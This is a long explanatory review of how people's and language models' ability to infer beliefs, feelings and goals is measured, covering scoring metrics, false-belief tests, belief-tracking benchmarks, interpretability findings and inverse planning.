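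An answer key avoids these problems if the test's author controls the facts, as in a false-belief story. The author of an emotional intelligence test can't decide what a real person would feel, so the key rests on theory or on other people's judgement. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, found that six models averaged 81% on five such tests, compared with 56% for people. This is strong evidence that the models know which answers these tests count as correct, but weaker evidence that they can tell what a particular person feels. Hodges and colleagues note that, in the few studies that measured both, people's scores on common tests of reading nonverbal cues were unrelated to how well they inferred someone's actual thoughts and feelings.

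### Calculating the score ceiling

People answer inconsistently, so even a perfect predictor won't score 100%. Suppose the truthful answer to a question is yes for half of a group and no for the other half. Each person answers as if by coin flip a fraction r of the time and truthfully the rest.

Count yes as +1 and no as −1. Because the question is balanced, the answers average zero, and the correlation between two sets of answers is just the average of their products. Random answers contribute nothing to that average. A perfect predictor, which always gives the truthful answer, therefore correlates with people's recorded answers at 1 − r. If everyone answers twice, both answers are truthful only (1 − r) × (1 − r) of the time, which gives:

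correlation between two answers = (1 − r)²

correlation between a perfect predictor and one answer = 1 − r

With r = 0.2, these are 0.64 and 0.8. The perfect predictor matches 90% of the recorded answers, because it matches the 80% that are truthful and, by luck, half of the 20% that are random. A person's two answers match only 82% of the time.

An evaluator can estimate r by asking people the same question twice and taking the square root of the correlation between the two sets of answers. If the answers correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8. An evaluator could easily mistake 0.64 for the ceiling and conclude that a model scoring 0.7 knows people better than they know themselves, even though 0.7 is below the true ceiling of 0.8.

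The calculation assumes that the random answers are independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, they look more consistent than they are, and the calculated ceiling is too high. If they change their minds between the two dates, the ceiling is too low for predicting what they thought on the first date. Some real surveys also have noisier questions than others. A later section shows this with estimates from a study of life-story interviews.

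Averaging several answers from each person raises the best possible score because some of the noise cancels out. In the example, a perfect predictor would correlate with the average of two answers at about 0.88.

A predictor has less room to show skill when most people would give the same answer. If 90% of people would truthfully say yes and r is still 0.2, the perfect predictor still agrees with 90% of the recorded answers. But a program that always guesses yes, using no information about individuals, now agrees with 82%, so the perfect predictor beats it by only eight percentage points.

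### Accuracy, F1, correlation and concordance

Accuracy is the percentage of guesses that are right. It works well when the possible answers are about equally common, but badly when one is rare. If 10 of 100 customers are angry, a model that labels everyone calm is 90% accurate but finds none of the angry customers.

F1 is better for that job. It combines precision, the share of the model's "angry" labels that are right, with recall, the share of the angry customers that it finds:

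F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a second model labels 12 customers angry and is right about 6 of them, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 0.6, so its F1 is about 0.55. It makes ten mistakes, so it is 90% accurate, the same as the model that called everyone calm, but that model has an F1 of zero for anger.

Correlation suits ratings on a scale because it measures whether guesses rise and fall with the real answers. Suppose four customers rate their own irritation as 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 7, and a model guesses 4, 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every guess is three points too high. That error may not matter to a company that wants to transfer its most irritated customers to a human agent first, but it matters a great deal if the assistant apologises to everyone it rates above 3.

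The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) counts such errors against the model:

CCC = 2 × covariance / (variance of reports + variance of guesses + squared difference between the averages)

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, and covariance measures how far two sets vary together. In the example, both variances and the covariance are 1.25 and the averages are 2.5 and 5.5, so the CCC is 2.5 / (1.25 + 1.25 + 9), or about 0.22. If the guesses had been only one point too high, it would have been 0.71. The CCC also falls when a model's guesses vary too little. Guesses of 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8 have the right order and the right average, but their CCC is only 0.38 because they are so close together.

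*The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* similarly distinguishes tracking accuracy, which is how closely a judgement moves with the criterion, from directional bias, which is a tendency to fall above or below it. A single correlation measures only tracking accuracy.

The same result can look better or worse depending on the measure. Epley's *Misunderstanding What Others Think, Believe, Feel, and Want* describes an experiment in which people predicted how their partners had answered 20 questions on a seven-point scale. They thought they had got 12.6 right, but on average they got 4.9 exactly right, compared with 2.85 for random guessing. That score sounds poor for couples who had been together about ten years, but the correlation between predictions and answers was 0.5, which sounds much better.

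### Baselines, from easiest to hardest

A score means little until one knows what a simpler predictor would have got. The usual baselines, roughly in order of difficulty, are:

1. Chance. With three flights to choose from, random guessing is right a third of the time.
2. The commonest answer. If 60% of customers take the direct flight, always guessing "direct" is right 60% of the time.
3. A simple regression. This is a formula that combines a few facts, such as the price difference and whether an employer is paying, with weights fitted to past customers.
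4. A stranger who has the same information as the model.
5. A friend or spouse, who also knows the person's history.

The order can change. A regression fitted to thousands of bookings may well beat a stranger, and sometimes a spouse.

Skipping the second and third baselines makes it easy to mistake knowledge of people in general for insight into one person. For example, Epley describes experiments in which members of a group guessed how the others would rate them. They predicted the group's average opinion of them fairly well (a correlation of 0.55) but could barely predict the opinions of particular members (0.13).

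Human baselines also depend on how hard people try. In an interview with Bye (2011), the psychologist William Ickes said that men did worse than women at inferring other people's thoughts until the researchers paid for accuracy, after which the men did just as well. A model that outscores unpaid volunteers may therefore still do worse than people who are motivated to be accurate.

### How well people read each other

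Ickes developed the best-known way of measuring empathic accuracy, which is how well someone infers another person's thoughts and feelings. Two people talk while a camera films them. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Next, each watches the recording again, paused at the points where the other person stopped it, and guesses what that person wrote. In another version, outsiders watch the recording and make the guesses.

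Judges compare each guess with the person's own account. *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* (Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues, 2016) gives a guess 2 points for essentially the same content, 1 for similar content and 0 for different content. The final score is the percentage of possible points. Someone who makes ten guesses, with one full match and two similar ones, earns 4 points out of 20, or 20%, though only 10% of the guesses fully matched.

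Ickes told Bye that strangers average about 20% and close friends about 30%, with married couples similar to friends or a little higher. Epley quotes Ickes as saying that close friends and married couples reach up to 35%. The baseline is about 5%, for people who rely on the general theme of a conversation and on stereotypes. Scores seem to top out at around 60%, but this is the highest level Ickes tends to see, and nobody has calculated that limit from how inconsistent people are.

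These figures are averages from particular situations. Hinnekens and colleagues filmed 155 couples discussing a source of conflict for 11 minutes. The couples had been together for 12 years on average, but their average scores were 19% to 22%, about the same as for Ickes's strangers. Individual scores ran from 0 to 68%. The method differed somewhat, because the tape stopped every 90 seconds instead of when someone remembered having a thought. People may also read a partner less accurately when the truth would threaten the relationship, as earlier studies found. It is safer to compare levels of closeness within a single study. In *Mind-Reading Accuracy in Intimate Relationships*, Thomas and Fletcher (2003) had dating partners, their friends and strangers judge the same people, and found that accuracy rose with acquaintance.

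People infer others' thoughts partly by applying what they know about groups. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, Hodges and Kezer (2021) asked 326 White American students to infer the thoughts of Middle Eastern men in filmed interviews. Students who relied on stereotypes did better, contrary to the researchers' expectations, perhaps because the stereotypes were less negative than the researchers had assumed. An earlier study of new mothers had found the same pattern. Much of a human score well above chance can therefore come from knowing what is typical.

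People infer what others think and feel better from words than from faces. Hodges and Kezer describe experiments in which people who only heard a conversation did about as well as people who also saw it. People who read a transcript did worse than those who heard the voices, but better than those who watched the video without the words. This is encouraging for language models, which often receive only the words.

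The result also depends on what people have to infer. In a rival method, the filmed person turns a dial to show how good or bad they felt from moment to moment, and viewers try to match those ratings. Hodges and colleagues know of one study that used both methods, and the two sets of scores were uncorrelated. Someone can follow how another person's mood changes without knowing what that person is thinking about. A model's correlation with dial ratings therefore can't be compared with Ickes's 20% for strangers. To compare a model with people, a researcher has to give both the same transcript, ask both for the same kind of guess, and have the same judges score the answers without knowing which came from the model.

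## Testing whether a model tracks what a person believes

What a choice reveals about a person's goal depends on what the person believed. Suppose the flight customer picks the flight that lands at noon on Tuesday, after the meeting has started. An observer who assumes that the customer has read the timetable will conclude that the meeting doesn't matter much, while one who knows that the customer has seen only the prices will conclude that the choice was a mistake.

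People act on what they think is true, so an action is evidence about both their beliefs and their goals, and an observer usually needs to know one to infer the other. In an example from Liao, Shen and colleagues' *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (2026), Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing there. She was trying to help if she thought the magazine was in the cabinet, but she was probably misleading him on purpose if she thought it was on the table.

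### The false-belief story and its control

In the best-known test of belief tracking, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the reader has to predict where she will look.

The reader has to track both where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is. The marble is in the box, but Sally last saw it in the basket and has learned nothing since, so she will look in the basket. Psychologists chose a false belief because a true one wouldn't show whether the reader was tracking what Sally believes. If Sally had watched Anne move the marble, a reader who only remembered where it was would also correctly answer "the box."

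A model that always names the first hiding place would get the false-belief story right every time, so a tester also needs the version in which Sally stays and watches the move, where that answer is wrong.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports scores that show why it matters to test both true and false beliefs. On a reworded set of such stories, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of the true-belief ones, because it treated characters as mistaken when they weren't. Testing only false beliefs would have missed these errors. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, tended to make the opposite mistake, scoring 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones.

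Half of the stories Trott and colleagues gave to open models were true-belief stories, so the models' scores don't have this problem. In that sample, models ten times larger were, on average, about eight percentage points more accurate.

### Altered stories

Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as a six-year-old child, a result that Keller and Eisenmann include in their review. Ullman then cast doubt on such results with a task that GPT-3.5 often got wrong, in which a character sees a transparent bag of popcorn with a misleading label. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) describes another variant, in which a trusted friend tells the character to ignore the label. The character should now expect popcorn, but some models still answered based on the label.

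Newer models do much better on both kinds of story. De Haan and colleagues gave classic stories to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 3 mini. All four got full marks on stories about what one character believes. On stories about what one character thinks another believes, only Grok 3 mini made a mistake.

They also wrote new versions of Ullman's alterations, in case the models had seen the originals in training. In one, Jake finds a see-through shoe box that contains children's toys but has "nike shoes" on the label. GPT-5, R1 and Claude all got full marks, but Claude got only half marks with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

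Without that reasoning, Claude could make strange mistakes. In another story, Jake puts the toys in the box himself and labels it as shoes. Claude answered that Jake would expect to find shoes because the label would override his memory of packing the toys. When asked why, it changed its answer and correctly explained that Jake would remember what he had just packed.

Nearly every model failed two of the new stories. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and leaves. Lin moves the flower to an aquarium and leaves too. Adu returns, not knowing what happened while he was away, and the model has to complete the sentence "Adu will look for the flower in the ...". The expected answer is the aquarium, since Adu can see the flower as soon as he walks in. GPT-5 got half marks and the other models got none. In the other story, Lin moves the flower from the top of a chest to the top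 of a suitcase, again in plain view, and every model scored zero.

De Haan and colleagues suspect that the models fail because they can't picture the scene. But the question is also a bit unfair, because "will look for" suggests that Adu hasn't spotted the flower yet, and a careful human reader might well answer "the bag". There are no human scores for these stories, and only one story for each alteration, so the result is weak evidence about belief tracking. Claude's reasoning on the suitcase story is more informative. It included the line "this is a classic false belief task", and Claude answered accordingly. This looks like the same habit that led o1-preview to treat characters as mistaken too often.

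In a study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models had to estimate how likely a character was to look in each of several coloured containers. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief and none to the one that actually held the object. The older GPT-4o sometimes wrongly assumed that the character would go to where the matching container had stood before it was moved.

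GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do at least as well on short stories like these, though this may not hold for longer stories.

### Longer stories and beliefs about beliefs

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 texts with several changes of location, some involving deception, misperception or delayed news. Models had to write an answer instead of picking one from a list. When they answered directly, GPT-6 Sol correctly identified a single character's belief 92% of the time, compared with 69.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 60% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Asking DeepSeek-V4-Pro to reason step by step raised its score to 76% on the half of the texts written as narratives. Current models can therefore still lose track of what one person believes, especially when they answer directly.

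The harder questions in this test concern beliefs about beliefs, which matter in ordinary conversation. For example, the flight customer may have written "whichever" because they think the assistant already knows about the meeting and has offered only flights that arrive in time. To spot this, the assistant has to work out what the customer thinks it knows.

Many tests of this ability are easier than they look. Suppose Amy and Ben both watch someone put a cake in the fridge. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" sounds complicated, but a reader can answer "the fridge" from that one event, without thinking about Amy or Ben. Now suppose Ben leaves and Amy sees the cake go into the cupboard. Amy's own belief depends on the second event, while what she thinks Ben believes still depends on the first. You et al. call the number of separate events needed in this way the question's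 effective order, which is 1 in the first version and 2 in the second.

By this measure, only 3 of the 120 hardest questions in Hi-ToM, a 2023 test, had the four levels that their wording suggested. For 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the answer to a simpler question or the object's actual location. A model could therefore score high on "fourth-order theory of mind" without tracking four levels of belief.

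In their own test, every question needs as many events as it has levels. On two-level questions, such as what the customer thinks the assistant knows, GPT-6 Sol scored 62% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 33%. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help GPT-6 Sol on these questions. On four-level questions, four leading models averaged 20%. People scored about 9% on questions with four or five levels, but they saw only three stories and couldn't reread them, so the comparison is unfair to them. The two-level scores are more worrying than the four-level ones because few customers need an assistant that can follow four levels.

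A right answer to a simple question can also hide a mistake about a harder one. In an example from *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly predicts that Bob will look in the box, but when it has to list everyone's beliefs, it is wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob didn't see the move, so he should think Alice still believes the ball is in the box.

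Bawatneh and colleagues scored models on such lists for 895 stories. The best model reached an F1 of about 62%. The models were weakest at identifying which facts each character knew or shared with others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answer key, after the researchers had checked its work against human annotations on 21 stories. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore only be differences from Claude's answers.

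Games give models less chance to rely on familiar plots. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two copies of a model must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one plays a chef and the other a pilot, and only the chef knows the other's profession. The pilot has no reason to pick a cooking word, so both should pick the flying word. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this almost every time, while most of the other models did so in only 20–30% of games. The weaker models often confused what they knew with what their partner knew.

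When neither player knew the other's profession, the sensible choice was a common word unrelated to either profession. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled with this unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge. Each condition had only ten scenarios, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the best model and the rest was large. GPT-5 can also use what it knows about beliefs to change them. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) found that it did better than people at moving objects and characters so that someone would end up with a particular belief.

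### Letting a program keep track of who saw what

A model can get a belief question wrong by misreading the story, losing track of events, or drawing the wrong conclusion about what someone believes. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tried to separate these causes by giving part of the work to an ordinary program.

They used the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal language for describing actions. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. For example, to open a fridge, a character must be in the same place as it. Afterwards the fridge is open and the character has seen everything in it. Other rules specify that people hear what someone says if they are present.

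The language model first translates the story's opening into this language, then the events into a list of actions. The program carries out each action whose conditions hold and ignores the rest. This produces a state trace, a step-by-step record of where everything is and what each character has seen or heard. The language model then answers the question using the trace. As with formal checking in mathematics, the program guarantees that each step follows from the rules, but the translation can still be wrong.

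Here is the trace for a story about Karen, who is in a kitchen. The fridge contains two dish bowls and a bottle of wine. The microwave contains a salmon, a condiment bottle and a bag of chips.

| Step | What Karen does | What the program adds to the things she has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Stands in the kitchen | Fridge, kitchen table, microwave |
| 1 | Opens the fridge | Two dish bowls, bottle of wine |
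| 2 | Closes the fridge | Nothing |
| 3 | Opens the microwave | Salmon, condiment bottle, bag of chips |
| 4 | Closes the microwave | Nothing |

The question is whether Karen has more likely been trying to get a bag of chips or a remote control. The expected answer is the remote control, because she saw the chips and left them there. GPT-4o had this correct trace and still chose the chips. Its output noted that leaving the chips suggested she wanted something else, but concluded that nothing she had done pointed to a remote control.

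Overall, though, the traces helped a great deal. Yi and colleagues compared using the traces with asking the same model to reason step by step from the original story. On MuMa-ToM, a test with several characters who act and talk, GPT-4o's score rose from 41.8% to 88.8% with the traces, while people scored 93.5%. On MMToM-QA, the source of the Karen story, its score rose from 61.4% to 88.3%, above the human score of 82.5%. The table separates the MMToM-QA results by question type.

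| Model | Questions | From the story | With the state trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 61.4% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4o | Beliefs | 85.3% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o | Goals | 43.5% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All | 69.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Beliefs | 93.3% | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Goals | 51.5% | 89.0% |

Yi and colleagues conclude that these tests mostly measure whether a model reads the events correctly and keeps track of them, and much less whether it can reason about minds. Their own inspection of the remaining errors seems to contradict this. Of 40 questions that GPT-4o still got wrong, 13 involved a faulty trace of the events, while in the other 27 the trace was correct but the model made a mistake about beliefs or goals.

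The two findings are compatible because they concern different sets of errors. The trace cut GPT-4o's error rate on MMToM-QA from 38.6% to 11.7%, removing about 70% of its errors, and it removed about 80% on MuMa-ToM. If two-thirds of the remaining MMToM-QA errors are mistakes about minds, those mistakes affect about 8% of all questions, which is equal to about a fifth of the original errors. This estimate is rough because the two-thirds figure comes from 40 cases from one model.

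But the trace supplied more than bookkeeping. Its most useful part is arguably the list of what each character has seen, and working that out is a large part of understanding what someone believes. Yi and colleagues themselves wrote the rules for what characters see and hear, so they gave the model a small theory of how people come to know things as well as a tidier version of the story.

The results by question type also complicate their conclusion. On MMToM-QA, most of the improvement came on questions about goals, while Claude's score on beliefs was already high and didn't improve. Claude could evidently follow events well enough to answer the belief questions, so its trouble with goals was probably not just a failure to follow them. Perhaps a plain list of what Karen saw and left behind made the relevant evidence harder to overlook.

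GPT-4o got most of the benefit without the program. When it translated the story into actions but didn't get the program's trace, it reached 77.4% on MMToM-QA and 79.6% on MuMa-ToM. It could extract the events well enough when that was its only task, but it did much worse when it had to extract, follow and interpret them all at once.

Even the count of 27 reasoning errors may be a little high. Yi and colleagues give Karen's story as an example of such an error, but the expected answer assumes that people take what they want as soon as they find it, and it requires Karen to be looking for a remote control in a fridge. GPT-4o may have been wrong about the test's simulated characters while making a fairly reasonable guess about real people.

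Liao and colleagues changed 50 stories so that an object moved to different places, with or without the character seeing it. Their system always tracked the object's real location correctly. When the character didn't see the move, the system was right about the character's belief only 22% of the time without a separate record for each character, compared with 99% with separate records. Tracking the facts is therefore little help in inferring beliefs if a system doesn't also record who has access to those facts.

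You et al. tried a similar division of labour with newer models. On the narrative half of their own test, turning the story into records and using a program to find the answer raised GPT-6 Sol's score from 58% to 78.4%. On the older Hi-ToM test, the same method raised it only from 80.3% to 82.4%. The program uses the same definitions they used to construct and check their own questions, which probably explains some of the larger gain.

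A travel company could apply this idea with little effort by recording which prices and arrival times appeared on the customer's screen. If the arrival times never appeared, the assistant would have a good reason to mention them before booking "whichever" flight. The record wouldn't show whether the customer had read what appeared.

### The same problem with fruit and with films

A person who understands how beliefs and desires lead to actions can apply that understanding to any subject. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o can do the same, using two stories with the same logical structure.

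In the first, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds. He likes apples, oranges or both. There are 9 combinations of beliefs, 3 possible desires and 9 combinations of actual contents, which makes 243 cases. GPT-4o had to predict which container Jason would open in each case.

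The actual contents shouldn't affect the prediction, because Jason doesn't know them. That leaves 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. He should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he does like. This is true in 4 of the 27, so a program that always answered "the box" would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o did better than that, and a model using beliefs, desires and effort fitted its answers better than any simpler model did.

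The second story takes place at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours, so the character can see only one. Each film is action, romance or a mixture, and the character has beliefs about each film's genre. Every version of the fruit story has a matching version here, with waiting in place of walking.

If GPT-4o were using one general understanding of people, its answers about fruit should predict its answers about films, but for actions the correlation was only 0.48. Muchovej and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the action and asked what the character believed or liked. The correlation was 0.78 for beliefs, only 0.18 for desires, and 0.39 when GPT-4o had to infer both together.

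They also checked whether GPT-4o's answers about each story were consistent with each other. Suppose Jason thinks the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples, and walks to the basket. If GPT-4o infers that he likes only apples, it should also predict that someone with those beliefs who likes only apples will walk to the basket. Its answers were often inconsistent in this way, and Muchovej and colleagues conclude that it has no single model of how mental states cause behaviour.

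The low correlation for desires is hard to interpret. If Jason opens the nearest box believing that it contains both fruits, he reveals almost nothing about which one he likes. A sensible observer then relies on general knowledge of people's tastes, which may differ between fruit and films. Waiting 85 minutes for a film may also seem better or worse than walking 50 steps. Muchovej and colleagues chose not to use human answers as the standard, so nobody knows how strongly people's answers to the two stories would correlate, and the correlation might be well below 1. GPT-4o's inconsistency within one story is better evidence against it, because differences between fruit and films can't explain that inconsistency.

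The study used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Muchovej and colleagues expected other models to behave similarly, but no one seems to have published a rerun on newer ones, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The method is still useful because anyone can write another matching pair of stories, and a model can't do well just by recognising Sally and Anne. The difference between beliefs and desires might also persist in newer models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did much better on beliefs than on goals in MMToM-QA when it worked from the story alone.

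### What happens inside a model that gets the answer right

A model could answer questions about false-belief stories correctly by using a special ability to reason about minds, memorised plots or some more general skill. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internals of two open models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to find out which.

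Sahin and colleagues studied the models' attention heads, small components that select information from earlier in the text and pass it on. Qwen has 1,920 of them. To find out what a head does, they ran the model on two stories that differed in one respect, copied the head's output from one run into the other, and measured how far the model's preference between the two possible answers shifted. A large shift means that the head carries information that affects the answer.

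In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before the owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In the matching story, she sees the move. One group of attention heads, in the middle layers, responded to whether Alice's belief was out of date. A mostly separate group in later layers retrieved the street name. When two stories differed in both the street name and whether her belief was out of date, the sum of the two groups' effects had a correlation of 0.98 with the combined effect.

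Sahin and colleagues then tested a version with a photograph instead of Alice. A photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue before it moves, and the model has to identify the truck's location in the picture. In another task, a few lines of computer code create a second list that is either a separate copy of the first, which keeps its old values when the first changes, or another name for the same list, which changes with it. Neither task involves anyone's beliefs, but largely the same heads detected the mismatch in these two tasks and the original one, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.87 between the patterns of effects.

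The signal also transferred from one task to another. One test measured how those heads' activity differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs, then added that difference while the model read about Alice. This pushed the model towards the alternative answer slightly more than the equivalent signal from belief stories did. The transfer was weaker in other directions. On code, for example, the signal from belief stories had only 36% of the effect of the signal from code itself, so the tasks share some of their mechanisms but probably not all of them.

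This is good evidence that these models don't just remember plots about marbles and boxes, because a memorised plot wouldn't help with a copied list. It also shows that success on a false-belief story doesn't require a mechanism used only for reasoning about minds. In people, by contrast, brain imaging has found a region that responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, though researchers dispute what that means.

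The experiment doesn't rule out that the models have components specialized for reasoning about minds. Its main comparison is between a true belief and a false one, so a component that does the same thing for both would be hard to detect. It also left out desires, intentions and beliefs about beliefs. Sahin and colleagues expect to find the same heads at work only in tasks that require noticing that two states of affairs differ, and working out why Karen left the chips in the microwave requires more than that.

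A general mismatch detector could still be very useful, even if the same heads also help with code. The booking assistant needs to detect that the customer's idea of the timetable differs from the real one. But the detector also has to work in complicated cases. Sclar and colleagues (2025) generated stories with more varied combinations of people entering, leaving, talking and moving things, and selected the ones that were difficult for models. GPT-4o got only 9% of those right. Sahin and colleagues haven't tested whether the heads they found still determine the answers in such stories.

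Their own stories each had only one outdated belief to track and two possible answers. If a couple were booking together and only one of them had seen the new timetable, the assistant would also have to track whose information was out of date.

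## Inferring goals and motives from what people do

Once an observer has worked out what a person believes, they can infer the person's goals by asking which ones would make the person's actions sensible. Most research on inferring goals builds on this idea. It works well in simple settings, but it depends on assumptions about how sensible people are, which observers can't confirm from behavior alone.

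### Working backwards from actions to goals

A planner starts with a goal and looks for actions that achieve it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that observers do the reverse. An observer considers what a person would do under each possible goal, and favours the goals that make the person's actual behaviour likely. In symbols:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

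P(goal), the prior, is how likely the goal seemed before the person acted. P(actions | goal), the likelihood, is how probable the observed actions would be if the person had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two numbers for each possible goal and then scales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a hotel guest is equally likely to be going to the station or the museum. Guests turn left at the first corner with probability 0.8 if they are going to the station and 0.3 if they are going to the museum. If this guest turns left, we multiply the starting probability of each destination by the probability of a left turn, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the station and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the museum. The probability of the station is then 0.40 / 0.55, or 73%. If the next corner has the same probabilities and the guest turns left again, the products become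 0.32 and 0.045, and the probability of the station rises to 88%.

The prior can matter as much as the actions. If only one guest in ten goes to the station, the same two left turns make it 44% likely that this guest is going there.

This helps explain the case of Karen, who saw a bag of chips in the microwave and left it there. The test's expected answer was that she was looking for a remote control, but GPT-4o answered that she was looking for the chips. Suppose that 95% of people who search a fridge and a microwave for one of these two things want the chips, and that one in ten of those people would leave the bag there for the moment. Karen is then still about twice as likely to be looking for the chips as for the remote control.

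Researchers usually calculate the likelihoods from a model of someone who plans fairly well but not perfectly. A common formula is:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero, the person chooses at random, and an observer learns nothing from the actions. In the hotel example, doubling β would change the 0.8 to 0.941 and the 0.3 to 0.155. After a single left turn, the probability that the guest is heading to the station would then be 86% instead of 73%. An observer who assumes that guests know the way therefore learns more from each turn, but makes a bigger mistake when the guest is lost.

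An observer who knows the goal can also predict what the person will do when circumstances change. If roadworks close the left turn, an observer who has inferred that the guest is going to the station can still predict what the guest will do, but one who has only noticed that the guest likes turning left cannot. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) applied an early version of the method to a simple animated world. Its model inferred a figure's goal and then predicted how the figure would act in a new situation.

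Listing the possible goals is easy when there are two destinations, but impractical for a message like "whichever flight". In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), a language model proposes the possible explanations and estimates the likelihoods, and a separate program then applies Bayes' rule. The belief-tracking experiments divided the work in a similar way, with a program recording who had seen what. The weakness of this method is that if the language model never proposes a goal, such as taking a trip to avoid a family gathering, that goal's probability stays at zero whatever the customer does.

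### Why behaviour doesn't settle what someone wants

Inverse planning picks the best explanation of a person's behaviour, but many explanations may fit equally well. Ng and Russell showed this in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), where they studied how to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function gives each situation a score, and the agent tries to maximise its total score.

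Even under Ng and Russell's simplifying assumption that the agent always acts optimally, many reward functions fit any given behaviour. In the most extreme case, a reward function that gives every situation a score of zero fits any behaviour, because an agent with nothing to gain or lose can't make a bad choice. Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring reward functions under which the observed behaviour clearly beats the alternatives. This is a reasonable way to avoid trivial answers, but it relies on a preference that the researchers added rather than inferred from the behaviour.

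Further choices can rule out some of the alternatives. A customer who pays $80 extra for a direct flight might value it at $81 or at $800, and a travel company could estimate the amount by raising the price until the customer switches to a connecting flight.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann describe a worse problem, which no number of further choices can solve. It arises when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. Behaviour comes from a goal together with a way of turning goals into actions, and an observer sees only the result of combining them. Here are three customers who all book the direct flight:

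| Customer | What the customer wants | How the customer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | A direct flight | Picks the option that best serves the goal |
| Perverse | Anything except a direct flight | Picks the option that worst serves the goal |
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit of clicking on direct flights |

The three can act identically in every possible situation, so more observation or experiments wouldn't tell them apart. For the sensible customer and the perverse one, this follows from the formula with β. The choice depends only on the product of β and the value, and reversing the sign of both leaves that product unchanged.

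Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer who chooses the simplest explanation won't necessarily choose the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses the explanation. Preferring simple explanations is therefore not enough to rule out the perverse customer, even though that explanation seems ridiculous.

A complete explanation of someone's behaviour must be able to generate that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so without mentioning goals. Adding the line "the person wants to do exactly this, and does what they want" to that program gives a complete explanation that is almost as short as any could be. The explanation is about as short if the added line is instead "the person wants to do the opposite, and always does what they don't want" or "the person wants nothing, and does this out of habit".

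The true explanation would describe the customer's real tastes, and also their impatience, forgetfulness and tendency to choose whatever is at the top of the page. It separates what the customer wanted from their mistakes. An explanation can reproduce the customer's behaviour without separating the two, so the true one is probably longer than the three silly ones.

A company that only wants to forecast the customer's next click can ignore these differences, because the three customers will click on the same things. But an assistant that is supposed to help should book the direct flight for the sensible customer and steer the perverse one away from it. So even a perfect score at predicting actions can show only that a model has found a description of the person that works for prediction, not that it has found the right goal. Most experiments in this area measure this kind of prediction.

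### Assuming that people are mostly sensible

An observer can combine what people do with the assumption that they mostly try to get what they want and mostly avoid obvious blunders, which rules out the perverse customer. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions can solve the problem, but argue that the assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour, and that an observer who gets them wrong will misread people systematically.

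Some evidence suggests that language models have made this mistake by assuming people are too rational. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues asked models to predict which of two gambles people would choose, using 9,831 problems that people had answered. By one simple standard, the rational choice is the gamble with the higher expected value, or average payout. For example, a 60% chance of $10 has an expected value of $6, so it beats a certain $5.

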